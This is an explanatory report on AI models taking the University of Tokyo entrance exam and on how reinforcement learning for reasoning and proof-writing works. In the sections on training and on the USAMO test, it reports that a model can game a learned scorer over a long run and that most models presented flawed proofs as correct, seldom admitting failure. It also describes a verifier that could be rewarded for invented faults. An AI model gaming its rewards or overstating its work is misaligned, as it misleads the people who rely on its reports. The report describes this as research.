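The results are close, given that different teachers marked different answers to questions supplied in different forms. Both panels scored the model far above the passing lines and gave it full marks in humanities mathematics. LifePrompt's science estimate is at or just above the top of Toshin's range, while its humanities estimate is slightly below the bottom. Generous marking by Kawaijuku's teachers alone wouldn't explain this, because it should have made both of LifePrompt's figures higher than Toshin's.

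History probably explains much of the disagreement in the humanities. With 15 out of 60 in World History, the model would need 257 of the other 300 points, or 86 percent, to reach 80 percent overall, even with full marks in mathematics. Either GPT-5.2 wrote better history answers for Toshin, perhaps because it had an explicit character limit, or Toshin's staff marked them more leniently.

The claim that ChatGPT beat the best human applicants also holds under Toshin's marks, but in the sciences the lead could be anything from about 5 points to nearly the 50 that LifePrompt announced. At the minimum of 80 percent, GPT-5.2 would have 352 second-stage points. With about 107 from the Common Test, its total would be 459 on either set of papers, 25 points above the best humanities student and 5 above the best science student. That 5-point lead depends on the Common Test result, because a score below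 about 92 percent in a science applicant's subjects would put the total under the best science student's 453.60.

The two tests differ most on which AI model is best. In LifePrompt's science results, ChatGPT was ahead of Gemini and apparently well ahead of Claude, while Toshin ranked Claude first, Gemini second and ChatGPT third. Toshin's use of newer versions of Claude and Gemini could explain much of this. Gemini needed only seven more points to draw level with ChatGPT, and two markers could easily differ by that much. Marking alone is less likely to explain Claude's move to first place. If Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 454 in LifePrompt's test and had a Common Test result like ChatGPT's, its second-stage score rate was below 79 percent. In Toshin's test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of at least 80 percent, and possibly nearly 90.

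Gemini scored higher than ChatGPT in the humanities in both tests. Neither Toshin nor LifePrompt has reported running a model several times on the same paper, so nobody knows how much the totals would vary between attempts. In Toshin's results, the gap between first and third place was less than 10 percentage points, or 44 points on the second stage.

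## How reasoning training changed the models

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason. In this method, a model tries answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with a form of reinforcement learning, but scored its answers based on human preferences.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in public and licensed text. OpenAI then tuned it on human ratings. In this method, people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which they prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers the separate model scores highly. OpenAI withheld the model's size, its data and the details of both stages.

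Most of GPT-4's exam ability came from pre-training. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the tuning that followed. Its results were very uneven across exams. It scored in about the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam and got 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics. But it got only 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a multiple-choice contest for American school pupils, which is about what random guessing would earn. These figures are for the March 2023 version, released a year before LifePrompt's test.

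GPT-4 could write out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought, when prompted to. OpenAI prompted it this way on a set of primary-school word problems, and it scored 92 percent. Writing out the working helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Later tokens can build on the intermediate results it has written down, so it doesn't have to fit the whole calculation into one step.

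OpenAI has not described any stage of GPT-4's training that rewarded written reasoning when it led to a correct answer. Human writing is also an imperfect example of such reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) points out that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

### Reasoning training, step by step

OpenAI has not published how it trained o1 or GPT-5.2 Thinking, so this section uses DeepSeek's paper, which describes a comparable method in detail. OpenAI's own method may differ in important ways. The paper is a fairly good guide to o1, because DeepSeek's R1 scored only five points lower than o1 on the 2025 Tokyo exam. It is a weaker guide to GPT-5.2 Thinking, which came out 11 months after R1.

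DeepSeek began with a base model, meaning one fresh from pre-training, and trained it on questions with known answers. Each round had four steps:

1. The model wrote 16 different solutions to the same question.
2. A program scored each solution. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases.
3. The training software compared each score with the average for the group.
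4. It adjusted the model so that solutions with above-average scores became likelier and the others less likely.

A score that a program can compute in this way is a checkable reward. The third step turns it into a group-relative advantage, A:

A = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. A right solution scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the group mean is 0.25. The population standard deviation, which divides by eight, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The table gives the same calculation for other groups of eight.

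| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage of a right solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success has the strongest effect, which is useful when a model can barely solve a problem. When all eight solutions fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

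The fourth step uses the advantage to decide how to change the model. Let ρ be the probability of a solution under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Training then increases the average of this quantity over the group:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

The quantity grows as ρ rises above 1 for a right solution, where A is positive, and as ρ falls for a wrong one. The clip function stops this growth once ρ has left a set range, which keeps single updates from becoming too large. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek used a very small β, 0.001, and replaced the earlier copy every 400 rounds.

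Each solution gets a single advantage, however many lines it has. A solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step gets the same +1.73 as a sound one. This matters because the entrance exam gives marks for the argument.

DeepSeek chose not to use learned scoring models, like the one in GPT-4's second stage, in this part of the training, because over a long run a model can find ways to get high scores without solving the problem. A program that compares two numbers is harder to exploit, but it works only for tasks like mathematics, coding and logic puzzles.

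### What the training did to DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds. In each round, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. At this stage it had no worked solutions written by people to imitate. DeepSeek tracked its progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training.

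The solutions also became much longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training, and DeepSeek quotes a solution in which the model breaks off, writes that this is an "aha moment" and starts the problem again. Longer solutions with more checking were presumably right more often, so the training made them more likely.

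R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read, and it sometimes switched between Chinese and English within a single solution. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the version in LifePrompt's test, in several stages. It first tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, after which the model's AIME accuracy was only 59.0 percent. A round of reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 74.0 percent. Further tuning, which included writing tasks, and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8 percent.

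### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model uses more of it when it writes a longer chain of thought, or when it writes many solutions and chooses among them.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, made reasoning the model's main selling point. o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time per question. OpenAI plotted both on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain took several times as much computation as the last. According to OpenAI, o1 had learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. DeepSeek later saw similar behaviour in R1-Zero. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, described o1 as applying step-by-step working both in training and in answering.

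The table shows OpenAI's 2024 results on that year's AIME. The baseline is GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4 that had no reasoning training. o1-preview was an early version of o1 that OpenAI released the same day.

| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved by majority vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

In the main text of the announcement, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's score as 12 percent and doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are far below o1's. OpenAI raised o1's score further, to 93 percent, by having it write 1,000 solutions per problem and picking one with a learned scoring function.

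Extra computation raised scores more after reasoning training. Choosing the most common answer from 64 attempts, instead of relying on one attempt, gained GPT-4o about four percentage points, o1-preview 12 and o1 nine, although o1 had much less room to improve. This method helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, which rarely happened with GPT-4o.

A higher token limit can also make up for less training. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 openly released models with their versions from before the last round of reinforcement learning. The earlier versions could already reason at length, but often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Yang selected problems on which the extra training had helped under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68 percent on these problems and the earlier versions 44 percent.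 With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the earlier versions reached 80 percent. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning under the tighter limit therefore came from finishing within it.

Scores for reasoning models are hard to compare without knowing how much computation each one used. OpenAI ran o1 at maximum computation for its 2024 figures. The coverage of LifePrompt's tests includes the models' names but not their effort settings, so o1 may have worked for less time on the Tokyo papers than on the AIME.

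Effort alone may not explain why o1 scored 74 percent on the AIME but only 32 percent on the University of Tokyo's mathematics exam for science applicants, where explanations also counted toward the score.

### What OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, it compared the Thinking version with GPT-5.1 Thinking, its immediate predecessor. The mathematics and science results were:

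| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, contest mathematics | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| HMMT, February 2025, contest mathematics | 96.3% | 99.4% |
| FrontierMath tiers 1 to 3, expert-level mathematics | 31.0% | 40.3% |
| FrontierMath tier 4, its hardest problems | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 88.1% | 92.4% |

The two contests were almost too easy for GPT-5.2 Thinking and its predecessor. The contest questions had also been public for most of a year, so some could have been in the training data. FrontierMath is more informative because both models still failed most of it. The nine-point gain on its first three tiers is a real advance. For FrontierMath, the models used a programming tool that they did not have in the contests.

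The comparison slightly favours the newer model. OpenAI ran each model at its highest effort setting, which was "high" for GPT-5.1 Thinking and a new level, "xhigh", for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more test-time compute, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison at equal effort.

OpenAI also did not explain how it had trained GPT-5.2 Thinking. It attributed the gains to better multi-step reasoning, more accurate handling of quantities and more reliable problem solving, which describe the improvement but not its cause. The model could have had a better base model, more reinforcement learning, better practice questions, or all of these.

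The only test in both the 2024 and the 2025 announcements is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4o scored 50.6 percent, o1 77.3 percent and GPT-5.2 Thinking 92.4 percent. The share of wrong answers fell by just over half with o1, and then by two-thirds with GPT-5.2 Thinking. So, at least in science, OpenAI's models improved about as much after reasoning training was introduced as they did when it was introduced. The Common Test results follow a similar pattern.

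### Whether the training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives a model new abilities or only draws out what its base model could already do. If it only draws out existing abilities, the 2026 result, a large advance over o1, probably required a better base model, but if it adds new ones, more of the same training could have been enough.

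Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for the first view. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of attempts per problem can determine which model scores higher, as an invented example shows. A base model solves each of 100 problems in 2 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them in 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 2 problems and the trained model about 54. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model 60.

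Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in nearly every comparison they made. They compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens to hundreds of attempts. With one 32-billion-parameter model, the base version led by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that their trained versions wrote, which suggests that the models could already produce such solutions before the training.

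By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, improved the results regardless of how many attempts the model was given.

### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right final answer by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

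They also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 30 percent of the time, and a fifth of the model's solutions are sound. The average reward is then 0.42 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Sound solutions have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.42) ÷ 0.49, or about +0.97, and faulty ones about −0.24. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though no program checks the reasoning and some faulty solutions get a reward.

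Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, so luck is unlikely to explain everything they found. The base model solved 25 very hard questions in a set of school problems and wrote at least one sound solution for 24 of them. But this was a small sample of fairly simple mathematics. Wen and colleagues covered far more solutions, but relied on a small reasoning model to judge them, with only some checks by people. Their result is good evidence that the training makes sound reasoning more common, but weaker evidence that the base model could never have produced it.

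### A few changed words

Experiments on the text that models generate mostly support the view that training draws out existing ability. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that a 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10.0 percent of 120 AIME problems on one attempt, and its trained version solved 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. Replacing only about 4 percent of the tokens raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, achieving 90.5 percent of the gain from training.

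The trained model usually opened with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2 percent. The word probably did this by steering the base model towards text that reads like a person thinking aloud, where careful working is common, rather than by adding mathematical knowledge. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that even where a trained model's token choices differ most from its base model's, the trained model's top choice was usually already plausible under the base model.

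A method still has to find the right 4 percent. Karan and Du (2025) reported in *Reasoning with Sampling* that a better way of sampling solutions from a base model matched reinforcement learning without any training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried the method on AIME problems and found no consistent gain. A long solution contains many plausible tokens, and on hard problems the base model's probabilities were a poor guide to choosing among them.

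Yang compared 20 models and found a similar result. When the earlier versions had enough space to finish their answers, most of the gain came from getting answers right more reliably. Problems that only the trained version could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that seemed to belong to this group and found that only about five did. But all these models had learned to reason at length before the training Yang measured, so the result does not cover the step from a base model to a reasoning model.

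Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internals of a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. Its accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, while its internal signals for a faulty step stayed about the same. They conclude that training makes a model put its best reasoning first without changing that reasoning, but a three-point gain on easy problems is weak evidence for such a general claim.

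### When training does add something

The zero advantages in the earlier table explain why it is hard to gain new ability through reinforcement learning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that if a model fails a problem on every attempt, the reward provides no signal to learn from. They therefore first showed the model worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, 20 in each of three rounds. With this method, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points above the base models, compared with half a point below after standard training. Since a teacher wrote the worked solutions, some of the new ability may have come from the teacher.

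Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, give the most convincing explanation of the conflicting results. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each had learned before reinforcement learning began. Pre-training covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those and on problems with up to 20 operations.

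On this account, the training adds ability at the edge of what a model can do and only improves reliability well inside it. The public mathematics sets in most of these experiments resemble material that base models have already seen a lot of. Other results fit reasonably well:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that training taught a model to link three to five sub-problems, but only if it had first seen examples with two.
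- *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on single mathematical skills and almost none on problems that needed a new kind of solution.
- *KARL* (2026) reports that, on tasks with many steps of interaction, a trained model did better in two attempts than its base in 16.

The *KARL* result is impressive, but some of Yue and colleagues' base models needed hundreds of attempts to catch up, far more than the 16 used here. The length of training may also matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mostly taught a model to lay out its answers properly. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 percent, and part of that gain came from better reasoning.

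Most of these experiments used far smaller models than OpenAI's and much shorter training. OpenAI has not released the base models behind o1 or GPT-5.2 Thinking, so nobody outside the company can measure what each could do before its reasoning training. Whether the training created a new ability or made an existing one more reliable matters less for an exam score than for theory, because an applicant gets only one attempt. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 50 tries to nearly every time gains almost full marks for it either way. But o1 had already been through this kind of training when it scored 38. For GPT-5.2 Thinking to score 120, OpenAI must have trained it longer or better, started from a stronger base model, or given it something that a reward for final answers does not reliably teach.

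## Why mathematics rose from 38 to 120

o1 did well in contest mathematics in the same month that the University of Tokyo set the paper on which it scored 38. In February 2025 the website MathArena gave several models that year's AIME contest and ran each problem four times. Lemmata (2025), a newsletter that covers AI and mathematics, put the first 12 of the 15 problems among those that leading models could solve. o1 also solved the thirteenth in three of its four attempts. The leading models did about as well on these new problems as on the previous year's, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

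o1 gave the right answer to the fourteenth AIME problem once, but its reasoning was completely wrong. The attempt still counted as a success because the AIME is marked on the final answer alone. A teacher marking the same working for the Tokyo exam would have given it few points or none. If many of o1's right answers came with faulty or incomplete arguments, it could do well on the AIME and still lose two-thirds of the marks on the Tokyo exam.

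### How teachers mark written mathematics

Kawaijuku's marking scheme for ChatGPT's answers is not public, but other Japanese sources give a fair idea of what examiners look for. The sample answers in Hirosaki University's *令和７年度後期入試* (2025) note that markers of its 2025 mathematics exam gave weight to the steps leading to an answer and to the logic of the explanation. The answer to one question is log 2, but applicants first have to prove an inequality about an integral and then use it to sum an infinite series.

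In annual reviews of university entrance papers, two Kawaijuku mathematics teachers discuss how much justification an answer needs. Fumihiko Kimura (2026), in *2026大学入試分析 数学*, doubts that markers at Kagoshima University would accept "obvious from the graph" as a proof that a certain number exists. Susumu Hasegawa (2025), in *2025大学入試分析 数学*, warns pupils against answering a Tohoku University question in one line, even though the required probability is plainly zero. Both admit that they don't know the universities' marking criteria. Hasegawa also advises pupils who can't finish a question to write down what they can, because an incomplete solution earns partial credit.

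Question 2 of the science paper that o1 took shows how a correct answer can lose marks. Part 1 asks for a proof that log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, where log is the natural logarithm. Part 2 asks for the limit of this expression as n grows:

n × ∫₁² log((1 + x^(1/n)) ÷ 2) dx

A quick approximation gives the correct limit. When n is large, x^(1/n) is close to 1 + (log x) ÷ n, so the logarithm inside the integral is close to (log x) ÷ 2n. Multiplying by n leaves (log x) ÷ 2, and integrating that from 1 to 2 gives log 2 − ½, or about 0.193.

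As a proof, though, it has a hole. Both uses of "close to" introduce an error, the factor n then magnifies it, and the integral adds it up over every x between 1 and 2. The applicant has to show that the total error shrinks to zero. One way is to trap the expression between two bounds with the same limit:

- **Upper bound:** By part 1, the logarithm is at most (x^(1/n) − 1) ÷ 2. Integrating this and multiplying by n gives [n ÷ 2(n + 1)] × [2n(2^(1/n) − 1) − 1]. Since n(2^(1/n) − 1) tends to log 2, the bound tends to log 2 − ½.
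- **Lower bound:** The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so (1 + x^(1/n)) ÷ 2 is at least x^(1/2n). The logarithm is therefore at least (log x) ÷ 2n, and the whole expression is at least log 2 − ½ for every n.

At n = 10 the bounds are 0.193 and 0.198, and at n = 100 they are less than 0.001 apart. Hasegawa considers the lower bound the hard part. He suggests two ways of finding it, including the one above, and notes that integration by parts gives the limit without using part 1.

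The table applies an invented 20-point marking scheme to three solutions, all of which prove part 1 and end with the right value.

| Part of the solution | Points available | Complete proof | Lower bound called "clear" | Quick method only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of part 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Upper bound and its limit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Lower bound | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
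| Total | 20 | 20 | 14 | 8 |

A program that compares final answers would give all three solutions the same reward. Training with that reward alone therefore doesn't favor the complete proof over the quick method on a question like this, unless working more carefully also makes the model's final answers more accurate.

### An American test of proofs in 2025

The best evidence that reasoning models had this weakness in early 2025 comes from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students who did well in earlier rounds such as the AIME. Its six problems require full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) started testing models on the March 2025 problems within hours of their release, before solutions could enter any training data.

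Each model tried every problem four times. The models were warned in the prompt that people would grade the proof, that stating the result was not enough and that they would lose marks for skipping important steps. Petrov's team removed the chain of thought and the model's name from each solution before passing it to four markers, who had all competed for their country at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two markers independently scored each solution out of seven.

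The USAMO does not publish its marking schemes, so Petrov and colleagues wrote their own. The first problem is to prove that, for large enough odd n, every digit of n^k written in base 2n is greater than a given number. They gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rearranging it into an easily bounded form, two for the bound and one for choosing a large enough n. A solution lost the last point if it did not also prove that n^k has at most k digits.

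o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation, averaged only 1.2 points out of 42. DeepSeek's R1, whose score on the Tokyo exam was close to o1's, averaged 2.0. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5 percent, and only one of the 168 solutions from those seven earned full marks. Petrov and colleagues did not test plain o1, but it would probably not have done much better than o1-pro.

The table gives the scores of six models. For comparison, the last column gives the marks that o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, gave the same solutions when it had the marking scheme and a correct solution.

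| Model | Human markers, out of 42 | o3-mini as marker, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 18.4 |

The lower three models in the table were added late, so the markers could partly tell which solutions were theirs. The problems had also been public for about two months when DeepSeek released the May version of R1. R1's jump from 2.0 to 12.6 is therefore less certain than the low scores of the original group. With only six problems, the test can separate the best models from the rest but can't rank models with similar scores.

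The markers recorded the first serious error in each solution. Most often it was a flaw in the logic, such as a step that did not follow from the one before. Some solutions, especially o3-mini's, dismissed a crucial step as trivial. Others checked a pattern for a few small numbers and asserted that it always held, which often works when only the answer counts. Calculation errors were rare, except in the original R1's solutions. The markers found the solutions from o1-pro and o3-mini clear and well organised, but a solution that looked like a proof could still earn almost nothing.

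Some errors show obvious signs of training on final answers. Developers usually tell a model to put its answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. One model, QwQ, correctly found that every even number satisfied the condition in problem 5, but boxed only the number 2.

The models also almost always presented their solutions as correct. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but Petrov and colleagues singled out only two attempts, both by o3, in which the model wrote that it had no rigorous solution. A model that can't find the gaps in its own proof is unlikely to go back and fill them.

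The USAMO is much harder than the Tokyo exam, so o1-pro's 3 percent does not conflict with o1's 32 percent. Tokyo's questions often lead applicants through easier parts first, and some need more calculation than proof. Hasegawa points out that the last part of question 1 in 2025 asks for the length of a curve as a polynomial. An alert applicant can infer from this that the square root in the integral must simplify. o1 could have earned marks on parts like these without being able to write an original proof.

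### Gold and perfect scores at the International Olympiad

Models improved quickly at proofs after that spring. The IMO, the world's leading mathematics contest for school pupils, also has six problems that require proofs. Google's systems had reached a silver-medal score there in 2024 by solving four of the six, but they took two to three days. One of them, AlphaProof, searched for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, rather than writing solutions for a human marker.

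In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level, according to Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, an AFP report from July 2026. Google's model wrote its solutions in ordinary language. These results came five months after the Tokyo exam that o1 took and five months before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. By the time of that release, OpenAI therefore had at least one model that could write proofs well above the standard of a university entrance exam. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of that model's training it used for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

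In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced that its model had earned full marks on that month's IMO, a score that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Xiaohongshu submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Deedy Das, an investor, ran the same problems through four other models, including one from OpenAI, and reported 42 out of 42 for each, but no official markers graded those answers.

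The perfect scores came too late to explain the Tokyo result in February, but they make it less surprising. In about 16 months, leading models went from almost no points on the USAMO to full marks on a contest of at least similar difficulty. The Tokyo paper is easier than either contest, so a perfect score on it between those two results fits that improvement.

### Training a model to write proofs

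To train a model on proofs with reinforcement learning, a developer needs a way to score them. A simple program can check a numerical answer but can't tell whether a written proof is correct. People can, but they are too slow to mark the millions of solutions that a long training run produces. A language model that hasn't been trained to grade proofs is unreliable. In the USAMO test, o3-mini gave the best and worst models almost the same mark.

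A model can write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO this way. But an entrance exam requires an explanation that a person can follow, and skill in Lean does not automatically carry over to writing one.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek took another approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* and trained a language model to mark proofs. They wanted an alternative to the final-answer rewards used to train R1, which don't work for problems that ask only for a proof. The DeepSeek model they started with, which had not been trained specifically for proofs, tended to write short proofs with errors. Kawaijuku's markers found the same two faults in o1's Tokyo answers.

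They first built the marker, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a mostly sound one with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier then learned to write a list of faults and give a score. Its reward depended on how close its score s′ was to the mathematician's score s:

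score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

For example, if the mathematician gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, the verifier's reward was 0.5. But a verifier can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score, even if the faults it lists aren't there. A model trained on its reports would then waste effort on errors that don't exist.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the faults in the verifier's report are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier was no longer rewarded for a correct score with invented faults. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

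With a usable marker in place, they trained the model that writes the proofs, the generator. At first, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, much as the models in the USAMO test had done. They therefore had it write an assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

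The assessment score combines how accurately the generator marks its own proof with the quality of its written report. Answers in the wrong format earn nothing. The table gives the highest reward the generator could earn in five situations.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score for it | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0, fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
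| 0.5, small errors or omissions | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, small errors or omissions | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1, complete | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator always earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a higher one still for fixing it. It therefore does best if it looks for gaps in its proof and repairs them before it finishes. On the Tokyo limit question, such a verifier would probably give 0.5 to a solution that calls the lower bound clear without proving it, whereas a program that checks only the final answer would give it full credit.

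As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. For each new proof, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check every fault it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof got a 1. If enough runs agreed on a lower score because of confirmed faults, the proof got that score. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely.

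The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's judgement. Reaching them required a great deal of test-time compute. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

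Shao and colleagues also tested single attempts on 91 easier problems, at about the level of a Chinese national high-school league. Their model did better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking in algebra, geometry, number theory, combinatorics and inequalities. Their own verifier marked this test, which may have favoured a model trained to score well on it. They did not train a second copy of the model for the same length of time on final answers alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the verifier rather than a stronger base model or more training.

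*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that a company could train a model to write rigorous proofs by late 2025, before GPT-5.2 came out. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used a verifier, formal proofs, human marking or something else.

### How much of the 82 points better proofs explain

The most direct evidence from the Tokyo exam comes from Kawaijuku's markers. According to Asia Business Daily, they praised GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning on the science mathematics paper as extremely sophisticated and found its answers much closer to model solutions than the 2025 answers had been. Toshin's teachers independently reached a similar view of the models' written reasoning.

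Toshin's marks also partly support Kawaijuku's perfect score. Kimura notes that the 2026 science and humanities papers shared a probability question and two parts of a question on tangents to a cubic curve. Toshin gave GPT-5.2 full marks in humanities mathematics, so a second panel found nothing wrong with its answers to the shared questions, which make up about a quarter of the science paper.

Better write-ups can't account for the whole gain, however. GPT-5.2 Thinking also had to solve problems that few applicants could. Kimura considered the second part of question 6, on the divisors of whole numbers, very hard to solve in the time allowed. Full marks on the paper mean that the model both solved it and explained it well.

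o1, for its part, probably failed to solve some of the 2025 questions at all. Asia Business Daily reports that it got fewer than half of them right because of mistakes and thin explanations, without separating wrong answers from right answers with poor arguments. Hasegawa describes nearly all of that year's science questions as hard to finish, and he expected most applicants to get no further than the first part of question 5, a counting problem.

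The rough calculation in the table shows how much depends on this missing detail. It assumes that o1 reached the right final answer on a given share of the paper and earned all 38 of its points on that share.

| Share of the paper with a right final answer (assumed) | Points lost despite a right answer | Points lost without a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 74%, o1's rate on the 2024 AIME | 51 | 31 |
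| 50% | 22 | 60 |
| 32% | 0 | 82 |

In the first case, o1 lost more than half of the 82 points to faulty or missing justification. In the last, it lost none that way and failed to solve two-thirds of the paper. The markers' complaint about thin explanations makes the last case unlikely, but the public record can't narrow the range much further. Any partial credit for questions o1 didn't solve would raise the numbers in the middle column, because fewer of its 38 points would then have come from right answers. Misreading a figure has nothing to do with proofs, so points lost that way would belong in the last column.

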